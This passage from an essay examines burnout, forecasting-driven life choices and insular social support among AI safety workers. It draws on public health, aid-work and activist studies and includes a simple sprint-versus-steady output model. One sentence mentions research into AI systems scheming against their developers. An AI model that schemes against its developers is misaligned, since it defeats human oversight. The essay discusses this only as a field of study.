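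One possible explanation is that people who worked long hours did more of the distressing work on COVID-19. *Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation* (Koné, Horter and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the 2021 answers in a way that makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Among people who spent at least 76% of their time on COVID-19, the share with PTSD symptoms still rose with hours, from 36% to 47% to 59%. Long hours probably did some of the damage, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

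### How soon AI safety workers expect a catastrophe

Public health workers knew that pandemics end, even if they didn't know when, but many AI safety workers expect things to get more dangerous each year. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Nate Soares said on a podcast that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left, according to Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

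Planning a life around a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years is very different from planning around a 50% chance. If the risk were the same every year, the first would be about 1% a year and the second about 7%. Even at the higher risk, humanity would have about an 81% chance of surviving the next three years.

Forecasts of the technology vary just as widely. In February 2026, 59 leading people in AI safety and related fields estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of today's jobs. Their answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Organisers had invited them to a meeting about existential risk, so the group probably included few people who consider the danger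 small.

A single forecaster can be very uncertain too. In April 2026, the median forecast for superintelligence from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for short timelines, was 2030, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026). He also gave a 25% chance that AI better than people at nearly every task would exist by the end of 2027. His January forecast gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive until after 2195. Someone who remembers only the median will plan as if 2030 were a deadline.

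Such AI could also arrive without ending the world. A person who expects it in 2030, with a 25% chance that it goes catastrophically wrong, should still think they will probably be alive in 2040.

### Decisions about children, savings and holidays

Some people have already cut back on saving for the future. Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but has put nothing into it for about ten years. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, the forum user tobyj describes meeting a cheerful alignment researcher at a London party in 2022. The researcher said nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Kokotajlo is spending down his savings and has less money each year. He told this to the journalist Rob Price, and 不懂经 (2026) reprinted Price's Business Insider feature in Chinese in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*.

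Price also interviewed a young safety researcher, identified by the pseudonym Henry, who saw about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Henry had sworn off dating to concentrate on the work and gave a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. In his spare time he was planning a shelter against engineered diseases, with an inflated tent, air filters and three years of food, for less than $10,000. Because even his leisure was about the catastrophe, it offered him little psychological detachment from his work.

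A contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, whose AI timeline shortened by about twenty years within months, compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. The contributor sought counselling and mental health care, and found that antidepressants helped. They still save for retirement but spend more on enjoying life and give more parties for loved ones.

Decisions about children are harder to reverse. One parent put off a second child indefinitely when short timelines began to seem likely in 2020, although both partners wanted one, but Rodriguez had a child. She also said that people in the field can see every board game or holiday as time they aren't spending on reducing the risk, and Greenberg recalled being unable to enjoy weekends when he was younger.

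People can reasonably let their expectations affect these choices. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes that people estimate the chance that AI will not have transformed the world by the time they retire, and save that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% would save 40% of the normal amount.

The rule is crude, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose a woman will work for forty years and expects a 40% chance of needing twenty years of retirement income. If there is no interest and each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction, she should save about half as much as someone who is sure to retire, because running short of money hurts more than having a bit less while she works. Neither the rule nor the calculation supports saving nothing. Both assume that money would be useless after AI transforms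 the world, but she might lose her job to AI and need her savings sooner.

In a comment on *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), Ustice argued that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. The same reasoning applies to decisions about children and health. A person can ask how she would feel about the decision in 2046 if the world were still here, and how easily she could undo it. At forty-five she could restart a pension and save more, but she might no longer be able to have a child.

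### The argument for working flat out

Someone who accepts all this may keep saving for retirement and still see no excuse for a free Saturday. Her argument usually runs like this:

1. The stakes are vast, since everyone alive could die.
2. Time is short.
3. Each hour of work makes catastrophe a little less likely.
4. So every hour of rest costs lives in expectation, and she can't justify it.

Most people in AI safety accept that billions of lives may be at risk. Stakes that large raise the value of everything that affects a researcher's work, including sleep, good judgement and being able to work next year. Losing two years to burnout is thousands of times worse than losing an hour of work to rest. The stakes give her a strong reason to increase her total contribution, but she still has to work out how.

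Whether the second premise, that time is short, is true depends on the forecast, and "short" can describe both a vote in three weeks and a possible catastrophe in eight years. Both are urgent, but nobody can work at full intensity for eight years. A tester may reasonably work late for a fortnight before a release if the date is fixed and the results will affect what the company does, but she needs a different plan if every fortnight is like that.

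The third premise is the weakest, because it treats all hours as equal. Greenberg and his co-author Jeremy Stevenson describe productivity as the product of time, efficiency and the importance of the task. Suppose a researcher goes from 40 to 60 hours a week and her average efficiency falls by 30%. She now gets as much done in 60 hours as she used to in 42. If she instead spends a few quiet days looking for a project twice as important and finds one, she doubles the value of her work without adding hours. These numbers are invented, and someone whose efficiency fell by only 5% would gain much more from the longer week. But adding hours is the easiest of the three changes to think of, and Greenberg admits he keeps defaulting to it.

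An hour spent working or resting can also affect the hours that follow. Greenberg compares researchers to Olympic athletes, who train hard but build in real rest even if they care only about winning. The comparison is only partly fair, because athletes know the date of the race, whereas an AI safety worker may not find out until afterwards which month mattered most.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated moral premise, that rest is justified only if it doesn't reduce the total work done. Someone who cares about her friends for their own sake, as Greenberg recommends, can reject that premise without disputing the stakes. Rodriguez noted that some people in the field are suspicious of talk about sustainability, because someone who wanted a free weekend would say the same thing. She replied that something can be both pleasant and useful. The suspicion is still worth taking seriously, since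 rest doesn't always increase output and some people probably could do more.

### A sprinter and a steady worker

A simple model shows when working flat out would produce more than working steadily. Someone working flat out produces 1.25 units of work a month and has a 3% risk of burning out each month. A steady worker produces 1 unit a month, with a 0.5% monthly risk. In this model, anyone who burns out never produces anything again.

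If a person produces r per month and has a monthly risk λ of stopping work, their expected total output over the T months until the deadline is r(1 − e^(−λT))/λ, where e^(−λT) is the chance that they are still working at the deadline.

| Months until the deadline | Sprinter's expected output | Steady worker's expected output | Chance the sprinter is still working | Chance the steady worker is still working |
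|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.6 | 11.6 | 70% | 94% |
| 19 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 57% | 91% |
| 36 | 27.5 | 32.9 | 34% | 84% |

The sprinter's total output stays ahead until about month 19, but by month 36 the steady worker leads by more than five units. The sprinter's monthly output falls behind after about nine months, because by then the chance that she has burned out cancels her extra speed. If the most important work comes just before the deadline, the steady worker is the better choice for any deadline more than about nine months away.

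Nobody has measured these rates in AI safety, and the answer depends heavily on them. If sprinting raises output by only 10%, the steady worker overtakes the sprinter around month 8. If the sprinter's monthly risk is 1.5% instead of 3%, she stays ahead for about four years. Someone who has worked long weeks for a decade and still enjoys them may have a low risk, or she may just have been lucky.

The assumption that burnout is permanent matters even more. If people recovered fully and went back to the same pace, the sprinter would do more work over a long career as long as she lost less than about ten and a half months to each burnout. Burnout is clearly not always permanent, since most of Greenberg's respondents had some experience of it and still worked in their fields. But people who had left for good were not among the respondents, and someone who goes back to sprinting after burning out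 may burn out sooner the next time.

The model also assumes that every month is equally risky. If strain builds up, the model overstates the risk of a two-month sprint and understates the risk of a two-year one. It assumes, too, that the value of a month's work stays the same. A researcher who gets better each year loses more by leaving early, whereas work that shapes a new law this spring may be worth more than the same work in three years. Finally, the model leaves out everything the researcher cares about besides output. If sprinting and steady work produced the same output, steady work would still be better because it leaves her evenings free.

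### An uncertain deadline favours the steady worker

People with short timelines often treat their best guess as a deadline and pace themselves to reach it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that her work must be done within 12 months and a 20% chance that she has 36. The average is just under 17 months, and if the deadline were fixed at 17 months, she would produce more by sprinting than by working steadily. But when both cases are weighted by their probabilities, working steadily has the higher expected output, at 15.9 units compared with 15.6 for sprinting.

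The steady worker loses only about one unit if the deadline comes early but gains more than five if it comes late, so sprinting would make sense only if the researcher were more than 85% sure of the early date. Few AI forecasts come close to that certainty.

Catastrophe could also have the same probability, μ, of arriving each month. Expected output is then r/(λ + μ), and the steady worker is expected to produce more than the sprinter whenever the average wait for catastrophe is longer than about ten and a half months. Even with a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years, which is close to Soares's view, the steady worker's expected output is 93 units and the sprinter's is 35. This gap again depends on burnout being permanent.

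A researcher might reply that her work matters most if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have prepared for it, and that the short deadline therefore deserves extra weight. This can justify a sprint if the difference is large enough. In the 80–20 example, a unit of work would have to be worth about 1.4 times as much in the 12-month case as in the 36-month case. Someone who relies on this reasoning should say why, since a frightened person will find it tempting whether or not it is sound.

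She can work steadily, sprint when there is a known date and a specific reason, and decide before each sprint when it will end.

### COVID-19 outlasted the sprint

In March 2020 the US government asked Americans to spend 15 days slowing the spread of the coronavirus. The World Health Organization ended the global health emergency more than three years later, in May 2023. Most of the public health staff in the CDC survey had worked over 40 hours in a typical week throughout the first year. When Koné and colleagues repeated the survey a year later, in March 2022, 26,069 people replied, and 48% still had symptoms of depression, anxiety or PTSD.

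By the second survey, the share of respondents who couldn't take time off had fallen from about 39% to 25%, and the share working more than 60 hours a week from 12% to 6%. The share with PTSD symptoms had fallen from 37% to 28%, but the share with suicidal thoughts had hardly changed. More rest may have helped, but the worst of the pandemic had also passed for many departments. Only 29% of respondents remembered answering in 2021, so the two surveys covered largely different people. Some of the most distressed workers may also have left public health. About 28% of respondents had left or were thinking of leaving, and 42% of this group had PTSD symptoms, compared with 23% of those who planned to stay.

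A health department that planned for a few hard weeks could have tired staff and vacancies by month 24. An AI safety team could make the same mistake more easily, because it has no case counts it can use to judge when a wave has passed. An outside event also eventually let many public health workers slow down. If capabilities keep rising, an AI safety team will have to choose its own stopping points, and its members may feel guilty about each one.

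### Expecting nuclear war in the early 1980s

Forty years earlier, many people had expected the world to end soon. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened after 1979, and both sides were deploying new missiles in Europe. Up to a million people marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In 1984 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger, to three minutes to midnight.

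Fear of nuclear war may have reduced saving. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans had tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock was closer to midnight. Many other things changed over those decades, so this is only suggestive, but it resembles what Soares and Kokotajlo describe. People who drew down their savings because they expected war before retirement had less to live on in old age.

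The absence of nuclear war doesn't prove that people were foolish to fear it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. An event with a 20% chance of happening doesn't happen four times out of five, and if nuclear war had happened, few people would be left to learn from it. AI also differs in that models may become much more capable during a year without catastrophe, whereas a year without nuclear war left the world much as it was. AI safety workers therefore can't assume that their fear will fade as the fear of nuclear war did.

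AI safety workers can learn from what happened to the campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1980s. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles, including those that many European protesters had marched against. A campaigner who had worked every weekend of 1983 because she expected war within a year might have been too exhausted by then to help persuade senators to ratify it.

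Soares draws on the same history when he refers to C. S. Lewis's advice about the atomic bomb. Lewis wanted the bomb to find people doing ordinary human things, such as playing tennis. Soares would rather it "find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties". Someone who lobbies for years will probably also need recreation such as tennis.

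## Colleagues as support in a small, closed community

For many AI safety workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, the most likely tennis partner also works on AI safety, and the two may spend half the game talking about the latest model. Friends in the same field can greatly help someone under strain, but it is risky to depend on them for everything.

### How support from other people works

People with supportive friends and relatives tend to be healthier than people without them. Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, compared two explanations. On the main-effect model, support helps people whether or not they are under stress, because it gives them good company, a stable place among other people and a sense of self-worth. On the buffering model, support helps mostly people under stress, because it reduces the effect stress has on them.

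Suppose researchers score testers' distress from 0 to 100. In a quiet month, testers with little support average 30 and well-supported testers average 20. Before a release, the averages rise to 50 and 40. The gap is 10 points both times, so support has a main effect but doesn't act as a buffer. If both groups had averaged 20 in the quiet month and the averages had risen to 50 and 30 before the release, support would have acted only as a buffer.

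Cohen and Wills found evidence for both models, depending on what researchers measured. Researchers who measured how well people fitted into a large social network tended to find a main effect, while those who asked whether people could get the kinds of help that stressful events call for tended to find buffering. The review *Social support* (2011) reports that decades of later research also produced evidence for both.

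Support can act as a buffer before or after stress sets in. A tester who knows that a colleague will check her analysis may not panic when a result looks odd. If she panics anyway, a friend can calm her down or help her find the mistake.

Cohen and Wills describe four kinds of support. Esteem support shows people that others value and accept them, faults included. Informational support is advice or help in understanding a problem. Companionship is spending free time together, and instrumental support is money or practical help. They expected esteem and informational support to help with most kinds of stress, since stress tends to make people feel helpless and doubt themselves. They expected companionship and instrumental support to help only when they meet the need behind the stress. For example, a weekly games night doesn't provide the job lead or help with rent that a fellow needs when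 her grant runs out.

In some studies of mortality, the main difference was between people with almost no social contacts and everyone else, and contacts beyond a moderate number seemed to add little benefit. Cohen and Wills thought this evidence was inconclusive, and it concerns death rates, not burnout. If distress follows a similar pattern, a researcher working alone in a distant city would gain much more from two colleagues than someone in Berkeley with forty friends in the field would gain from one more.

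### Aid workers before and after a deployment

*Psychological Distress, Depression, Anxiety, and Burnout among International Humanitarian Aid Workers* (Lopes Cardozo, Gotway Crawford and colleagues, 2012), which followed aid workers through a deployment, also measured their social support. The researchers recruited through 19 aid organisations and questioned 212 people before postings of three to twelve months, 169 of them on their return, and 154 again three to six months later.

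The share scoring above a questionnaire's cut-off for depression rose from 10.4% before deployment to 19.5% afterwards, and was still 20.1% at the last survey. Anxiety affected 11.8% on return, at least double either possible starting rate, but later subsided. The starting rate is uncertain because the published summary gives it as both 12 people and 3.8%, whereas 12 out of 212 is 5.7%.

People with more support were less likely to be depressed. Each extra point on the support scale was associated with about 11% lower odds, after adjusting for age, marital status, history of mental illness and other factors. For someone with a 20% chance of depression, five more points would correspond to a chance of about 12%. Well-supported workers were also more satisfied with life and felt a stronger sense of accomplishment at work.

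However, support had no reliable association with anxiety or emotional exhaustion. This is a serious gap because exhaustion is central to burnout. The sharp rise in burnout that other reviewers saw in this study was probably a rise in exhaustion alone, since only five people met all three criteria for burnout before they left.

The results look more like a main effect of support than like buffering against stress. The association between support and depression was about the same at all three surveys, including the one before anyone had left. If support had mainly softened the stress of deployment, the association should have been stronger afterwards. But the sample was too small to rule out buffering, and people about to fly to a crisis may already have been under stress. Depressed people may also feel less supported than they are, so the study can't show that support prevented depression.

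Lopes Cardozo et al. didn't report support from colleagues separately from support from friends and family, so their study doesn't prove that close teams protect people. They did count conflict with colleagues as a chronic stressor of deployment, along with heavy workloads and lack of recognition, and people with more of these stressors were more depressed and exhausted.

For some aid workers, people outside the job may matter more than colleagues. *Trauma-related mental health problems among national humanitarian staff* describes a survey in Kosovo in which local staff without access to their organisation's support services had no worse mental health than those with access. The reviewers suggest that local staff relied on their ordinary social lives, which foreign staff had left behind. A researcher who moves to California for a fellowship is more like the foreign staff.

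### When the strain comes from allies

*Racism, whiteness, and burnout in antiracism movements* (Gorski and Erakat, 2019) reports on interviews with 30 racial justice activists in the United States who had burned out. The activists had expected hostility from outside and knew they tended to overwork. They were much more shocked by the quarrels, clashes of ego and harsh judgements within the movement, and many said these were the main cause of their burnout.

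Gorski and Erakat then looked more closely at the 22 activists of colour in the group, who described white colleagues who dismissed their work, took credit for their ideas and held back when it was time to act. Gorski and his colleagues also identified in-fighting and marginalisation as one of three groups of causes in interviews with 17 animal rights activists.

It makes sense that a quarrel with an ally would hurt more than an attack from an opponent. When an opponent insults an activist, she can complain to her friends in the movement. If one of those friends insults her, she has a new source of stress and less support in coping with it.

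The interviews can't show how much burnout these quarrels cause. Gorski again interviewed only people who had burned out, whom he found through social media and other activists. People who stayed well may have quarrelled just as often. The activists may also have remembered the conflicts best because they were surprising, and exhausted people may start more arguments. But the aid worker study, which recruited people before their postings, also included conflict with colleagues among the stressors associated with exhaustion, so it is reasonable to treat conflict as a real risk of unknown size.

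AI safety workers have their own disputes with allies, for example over whether a decent person can work for an AI company. Many of them also live with people who disagree with them.

### One circle in the Bay Area

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the Bay Area, where researchers' friends, colleagues and partners often work in the same offices or at the AI companies. Much of the field's funding comes from a few connected donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.

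Ties between colleagues help people get work done. Alex Altair, who was choosing researchers for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Choosing people this way is a sensible way to save time, but it also means that a friendship in the field can decide whether someone gets a job.

A university organiser spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, an office that many AI safety organisations share. According to the organiser, people in the Bay Area can work, live and eat lunch with others in AI safety, go to an AI safety event in the evening, and spend the weekend with friends from the field. The organiser enjoyed much of this and found it less lonely than having an unusual career among people who don't understand it, but also saw a fair amount of burnout.

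One resident there arrived with good connections and was nearly sure of making a major life change to work in AI safety. They burned out quickly, went back towards a conventional career, and dropped some of the AI safety work they had been doing before. The organiser didn't think workload alone explained the burnout, since the resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life and was now surrounded by work. This is one observer's account of one summer in an unusually intense place, though the organiser suspects that other high-pressure fields may be similar.

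### Loneliness outside the hubs

Many people elsewhere have too few colleagues. In 2024, an organiser interviewed 35 people in Australia and New Zealand about their AI safety careers and then ran a survey. Of the 37 respondents, 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to.

Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 14 (39%) often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, and another 12 (33%) sometimes did. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they were lonelier than people in the Bay Area or other Australians of the same age. More than half were still trying to enter the field, which can be lonely in any profession.

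Respondents also rated fifteen barriers to their careers from 0 to 5. A shortage of well-paid local jobs ranked first, at 3.11, followed by a lack of mentors, at 3.03. A lack of strong local networks ranked only eighth, at 2.33. The organiser considered opening shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne. These might well relieve loneliness, but company is a poor substitute for a job or a mentor, as Cohen and Wills would predict.

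Isolation can also leave people with nobody to tell them that something is wrong. *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, 2026) describes trying to break into the field from a region with little access to its networks. The writer had repeatedly mistaken signs of poor mental health for failures of discipline, then put off writing about it for about six months, partly because timelines seemed too short for the post to help anyone. The writer had been prone to depression and suicidal thoughts for many years, so distance from the hubs was not the only cause. Still, a colleague who had made the same mistake might have recognised it sooner.

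Online contact helps somewhat. A reader of the Australian and New Zealand survey, who had spent about three years in places with little or no local effective altruism community, thought it was far worse than meeting in person but far better than nothing. A video call about once a month with the same few regulars had worked best for them, and almost anyone can arrange one.

### What happens when every tie is to the same people

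People in the Bay Area have the opposite problem. When colleagues are also housemates, friends and partners, the overlap can do harm in several ways.

The most obvious problem with a small, closed community is that it is hard to get a break from the subject. Suppose a researcher leaves her desk at seven after a bad day and wants to forget about it. Her housemate asks whether she has seen the new model's test results. She goes to a birthday party, where two guests are arguing about how soon AI will automate research. By midnight she has had almost no psychological detachment from work, even though she stopped working at seven.

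The people around her may also share assumptions that nobody checks. Suppose she thinks a forecast is as likely to be right as wrong. She also thinks each well-informed person who reaches it independently should double the odds that it is right. If five colleagues reached it independently, she should now be about 97% confident. But if four of them heard it from the fifth, she has only one independent opinion and should be about 67% confident. The two situations look the same to her unless she asks her colleagues where they got the forecast.

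People may not notice how much they influence one another. A colleague of the organiser at Constellation was bothered to find that he had picked up other people's gestures and way of speaking, so plainly that someone could tell who he was copying. Transformer cites a group of researchers who worry about a similar influence on research into whether AI systems scheme against their developers, because much of that research comes from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. The group still takes the risk of scheming seriously and wants more rigorous studies.

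Overlapping ties also make a quarrel riskier. Suppose the researcher rents a room from the man who leads her project, and he leaves her name off a paper. If she complains, she may have to find a new home and a new project in the same month. Their friends will feel they have to take sides, and one of them advises the foundation that will read her next grant application. She may well say nothing, in which case her team looks harmonious from outside and the project leader never learns that he treated her badly.

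Finally, alarm can spread quickly and seem to confirm itself. If someone tells three housemates an alarming rumour and they pass it on, she may hear it back from several friends within days and take this as a sign that it is true. After an AI incident in 2026, a writer on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field, noticed some people saying "we are in the endgame". The phrase was still rare, but the writer feared that it would become common and lead some people to do desperate things.

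Even kind, attentive friends can make one another more anxious. The psychologist Amanda Rose uses the term co-rumination for repeatedly discussing problems with a friend and dwelling on the bad feelings they cause. In a study published in 2007, Rose and her colleagues followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months. Those who co-ruminated more tended to become closer to their friends, but the girls among them also tended to become more depressed and anxious. Adults who talk about AI may differ from schoolgirls who talk about their troubles, but the result suggests that a conversation can strengthen a friendship and still leave both people feeling worse.

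### Harmful groups among rationalists

The worst examples of closed groups come from the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and overlaps with AI safety. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan (2025) interviewed ten people connected with groups that had gone badly wrong. Brennan is also a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's friends and former partners, who may have spoken more freely than to a stranger.

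At Leverage Research, an organisation that set out to develop a complete theory of psychology, researchers lived together and mostly dated and made friends within the group. The organisation arranged their meals, transport and post, and handled the mental health crises set off by long sessions of psychological questioning. Contact with the outside world often faded, and some people felt helpless when they left, though each of these arrangements could look considerate or thrifty. Some members came to believe in demons, and because research groups kept their work secret from one another, the healthier groups couldn't tell when others were in trouble.

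In a group called Black Lotus, the isolation was partly deliberate. When a follower objected to something the leader had done, the leader would ask several others what they thought. If three agreed with the objection and one didn't, he would send the one who disagreed to talk to the person who had complained. That person would never hear that most of the people he asked had agreed with them.

Most of Brennan's interviewees thought strange beliefs were the main cause and that isolation made matters worse. Some people were drawn in because they believed AI would soon end the world but couldn't get work preventing it. They spent many hours analysing their own psychology, hoping to become useful. Groups with practical work in the outside world did better. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into a shared house for young rationalists. He learned to program there and got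 better, although he and his housemates also believed that the future depended on them.

Such groups are rare. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm beyond having bad ideas. The best known, the Zizians, are linked to six violent deaths. Brennan calls the community as a whole remarkably functional, and one interviewee suspected that its troubled groups are no more common than those elsewhere, only more interesting to read about, though nobody has measured this. A shared house full of AI researchers is therefore very unlikely to become a cult, but its members may still find it hard to disagree with a housemate or move out.

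### Why outsiders may not understand

People in AI safety have good reason to turn to one another, because outsiders may dismiss their fear of AI. The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, gives the example of Bella, whose therapist treats this fear as irrational. She becomes more anxious because even her therapist doesn't understand her.

A colleague can ask Bella how she is sleeping without first debating whether the danger is real. In Cohen and Wills's terms, he gives her esteem support by accepting her fear, and he may have information her therapist lacks, for instance that a frightening result came from a faulty test.

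But an outsider can be useful without sharing the fear. The organiser at Constellation points out that believing in the danger, trusting the AI safety field and approving of someone's choices are separate judgements. A mother may accept that AI could be dangerous and still think her son was foolish to leave university. An old friend may respect the work but find the person doing it has become intense and hard to talk to. Such people can be wrong, but because they knew the person before, they may notice a change that newer friends can't see.

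It is also easier to rest with people outside the field. A researcher can't discuss evaluation results with a brother who has never heard of AI evaluations, so they talk about other things, such as his garden. He loves her whether or not her method works, while her colleagues' support may depend partly on her results.

### Arrangements that keep the support

Brennan advises people to belong to several social groups, to have friends who aren't rationalists, and to keep work, housing and therapy separate. The advice fits what psychologists know about support, though nobody has tested it on AI safety workers.

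The advice is also hard to follow. A fellow who moves to Berkeley for twelve weeks has little time to make new friends outside AI safety. She would do better to phone two old friends every week and join a group that already meets, such as a choir. Sharing a home with people in other jobs may help most, because it would give her company from outside the field every evening without taking extra time. Someone in Perth who has many friends outside the field but has never met another AI safety researcher needs contact with colleagues instead, and should start with the monthly call.

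Peer groups with members from several organisations are a promising compromise. Someone from another organisation can understand a tester's fear without being her manager, and may be able to tell her that a problem she considers normal is specific to her team. Staff at AI companies can't share confidential results with such a group, but they can say they haven't slept well since the last release.

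The field is so small, though, that a stranger in the group may matter to a member's career. Suppose 5% of potential members have some influence over the jobs or grants she wants. If she joins six of them at random, the chance that at least one has such influence is about 26%. Organisers could ask about this before forming the groups, but people change jobs, so members should also agree on what to do when one of them starts hiring. Because alarm spreads easily among worried people, groups would also be wise to spend part of each meeting on something other than AI.

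Separating emotional support from hiring and funding is the most important of these measures for people early in their careers. Many fellowships now have someone responsible for participants' wellbeing. A fellow who hopes for an extension has a strong reason to hide her insomnia from that person if she thinks the selectors will hear about it. The programme could give this role to someone from outside, or at least tell fellows in writing what staff will pass on and to whom. Therapy groups raise the same question of confidentiality.

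If everyone with a friend among the applicants withdrew from a funding decision, there might be no one left who understood the research. A foundation can still require its staff to declare close friendships, shared houses and romantic relationships with applicants, and give the final say to someone who has no such ties. Some good applicants would wait longer for an answer. The delay is probably worth it, because a researcher will find it easier to tell a colleague he is wrong if she knows he can't take away both her home and her grant.

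Individuals can also reduce their own risk of becoming trapped in a group. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people in the same organisation can have very different experiences, largely depending on whether they feel secure enough to object or leave. A few months' savings and a lease that doesn't depend on an employer would give a researcher some of that security. Before moving in with colleagues, she could consider where she would stay and whom she would call if she resigned.

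## Working without knowing whether it helps

To decide whether to stay, a researcher who can afford to leave her job needs some idea of whether the work does any good. In AI safety, that is often hard to find out.

### Why visible results protect people

Burnout includes a sense of achieving little, so people who can see what their work accomplishes have a defence against it. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that she can do what a situation requires. The psychologist Albert Bandura (1977) argued in *Self-efficacy* that this belief depends heavily on a person's own record. Successes strengthen it, and repeated failures weaken it, especially if the failures come early. Watching other people succeed and hearing encouragement also help, but usually less.

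People need a standard to judge whether something is a success. *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (Bandura, 1982) describes an experiment with children who were bad at arithmetic and uninterested in it. They all taught themselves from the same material over seven sessions, but some aimed to finish six pages each session and others aimed to finish all 42 pages by the end. The children with the nearer goal learned quickly, became confident and later chose to do more sums when they were free to do something else. The distant goal had no demonstrable effect. Bandura suggests that the same progress can disappoint people who measure it against a faraway target. An AI safety researcher who judges each week's work by whether humanity is safe yet is likely to be disappointed, even after making progress.

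Sums have right answers, though, and a weekly target helps little if someone can't tell whether she has met it. In a 1983 experiment by Bandura and Daniel Cervone, goals and feedback together motivated people more than either did alone, according to Macmillan's *Goals and feedback*. Neither experiment followed people through years of stressful work, so the link to burnout is plausible but indirect.

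Bandura also distinguished between believing that one can do something and believing that doing it will have the desired result. An evaluator without the imposter syndrome that most of Greenberg's respondents reported may know she can run a test well but still wonder whether the test makes AI any safer. Praising her skill won't answer that question.

### Success that looks like nothing happening

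A nurse in a feeding centre weighs a starving child, weighs him again a week later and can see that the food is working. Some of her patients die, so the feedback can be painful, but it comes quickly and she can act on it.

Climate scientists also get clear feedback, though much of it is discouraging. They agree on what to measure, such as average global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. They know the remedy is to stop adding greenhouse gases, but they see governments applying it too slowly. Even a climate scientist who doubts that anyone is listening has little reason to doubt that cutting emissions would help.

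Arms controllers can count the missiles destroyed under a treaty, but not any wars it prevented. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each side sent inspectors to check.

Public health staff may even be blamed when nothing happens. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, the epidemic never came, and critics accused officials of exaggerating the danger. The critics had a point, since the virus had barely spread beyond the base. But a campaign that stopped a real epidemic could have drawn the same complaints. Public health staff can sometimes tell whether a campaign worked by comparing a vaccinated district with an unvaccinated one. Arms controllers can't make that kind of comparison because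 they have only one world to observe, and neither can AI safety workers trying to prevent a catastrophe.

Even after a long quiet period, people who work to prevent rare disasters have learned very little about whether their work helps. Suppose an arms controller thinks her work is equally likely to halve the yearly risk of war, from 2% to 1%, or to do nothing. Ten years of peace are about 90% likely if the work helps and 82% if it doesn't. After ten peaceful years, she should be only about 53% confident that it helps, up from 50%.

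### What AI safety lacks

AI safety workers have no agreed measure of progress comparable to global temperature. They can measure how often a model lies on a particular test, but they don't agree on how much lowering that rate reduces the chance of catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute treats this problem as unsolved, and its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* sets researchers the task of turning the conceptual challenges of alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) into things they can measure.

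Correct findings also don't guarantee a correct judgement about safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses how researchers might combine many findings into an overall judgement of whether the next generation of AI is safe. The findings may share assumptions and methods, so they may all mislead in the same direction. If researchers misjudge how closely the findings are connected, the overall judgement can be wrong "even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong". Someone could therefore do careful, correct work for years and still contribute to a false sense of security.

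Some safety work may also speed up AI development. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step towards safety. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race between AI companies. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has defended working on it, while critics think it brought dangerous systems closer. Safety researchers may therefore worry that they are worsening the problem they want to solve, a worry that aid workers treating patients seldom have.

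Her colleagues often raise these doubts too. A commenter on *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* wrote that people on LessWrong criticise almost every line of AI safety research as useless or even harmful. The commenter admitted doing this too, and suspected that it wears researchers down. A newcomer replied that people in other fields can feel useful without doing anything ground-breaking. This is harder in AI safety because nobody has a great solution yet, so any work is open to heavy criticism.

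### How often experts agree about proposals

A researcher who can't measure her effect on the world might ask experienced colleagues whether her project is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some idea of how much she could learn from their answers. To find out whether AI models can judge safety research, the study first needed judgements that human experts agreed on.

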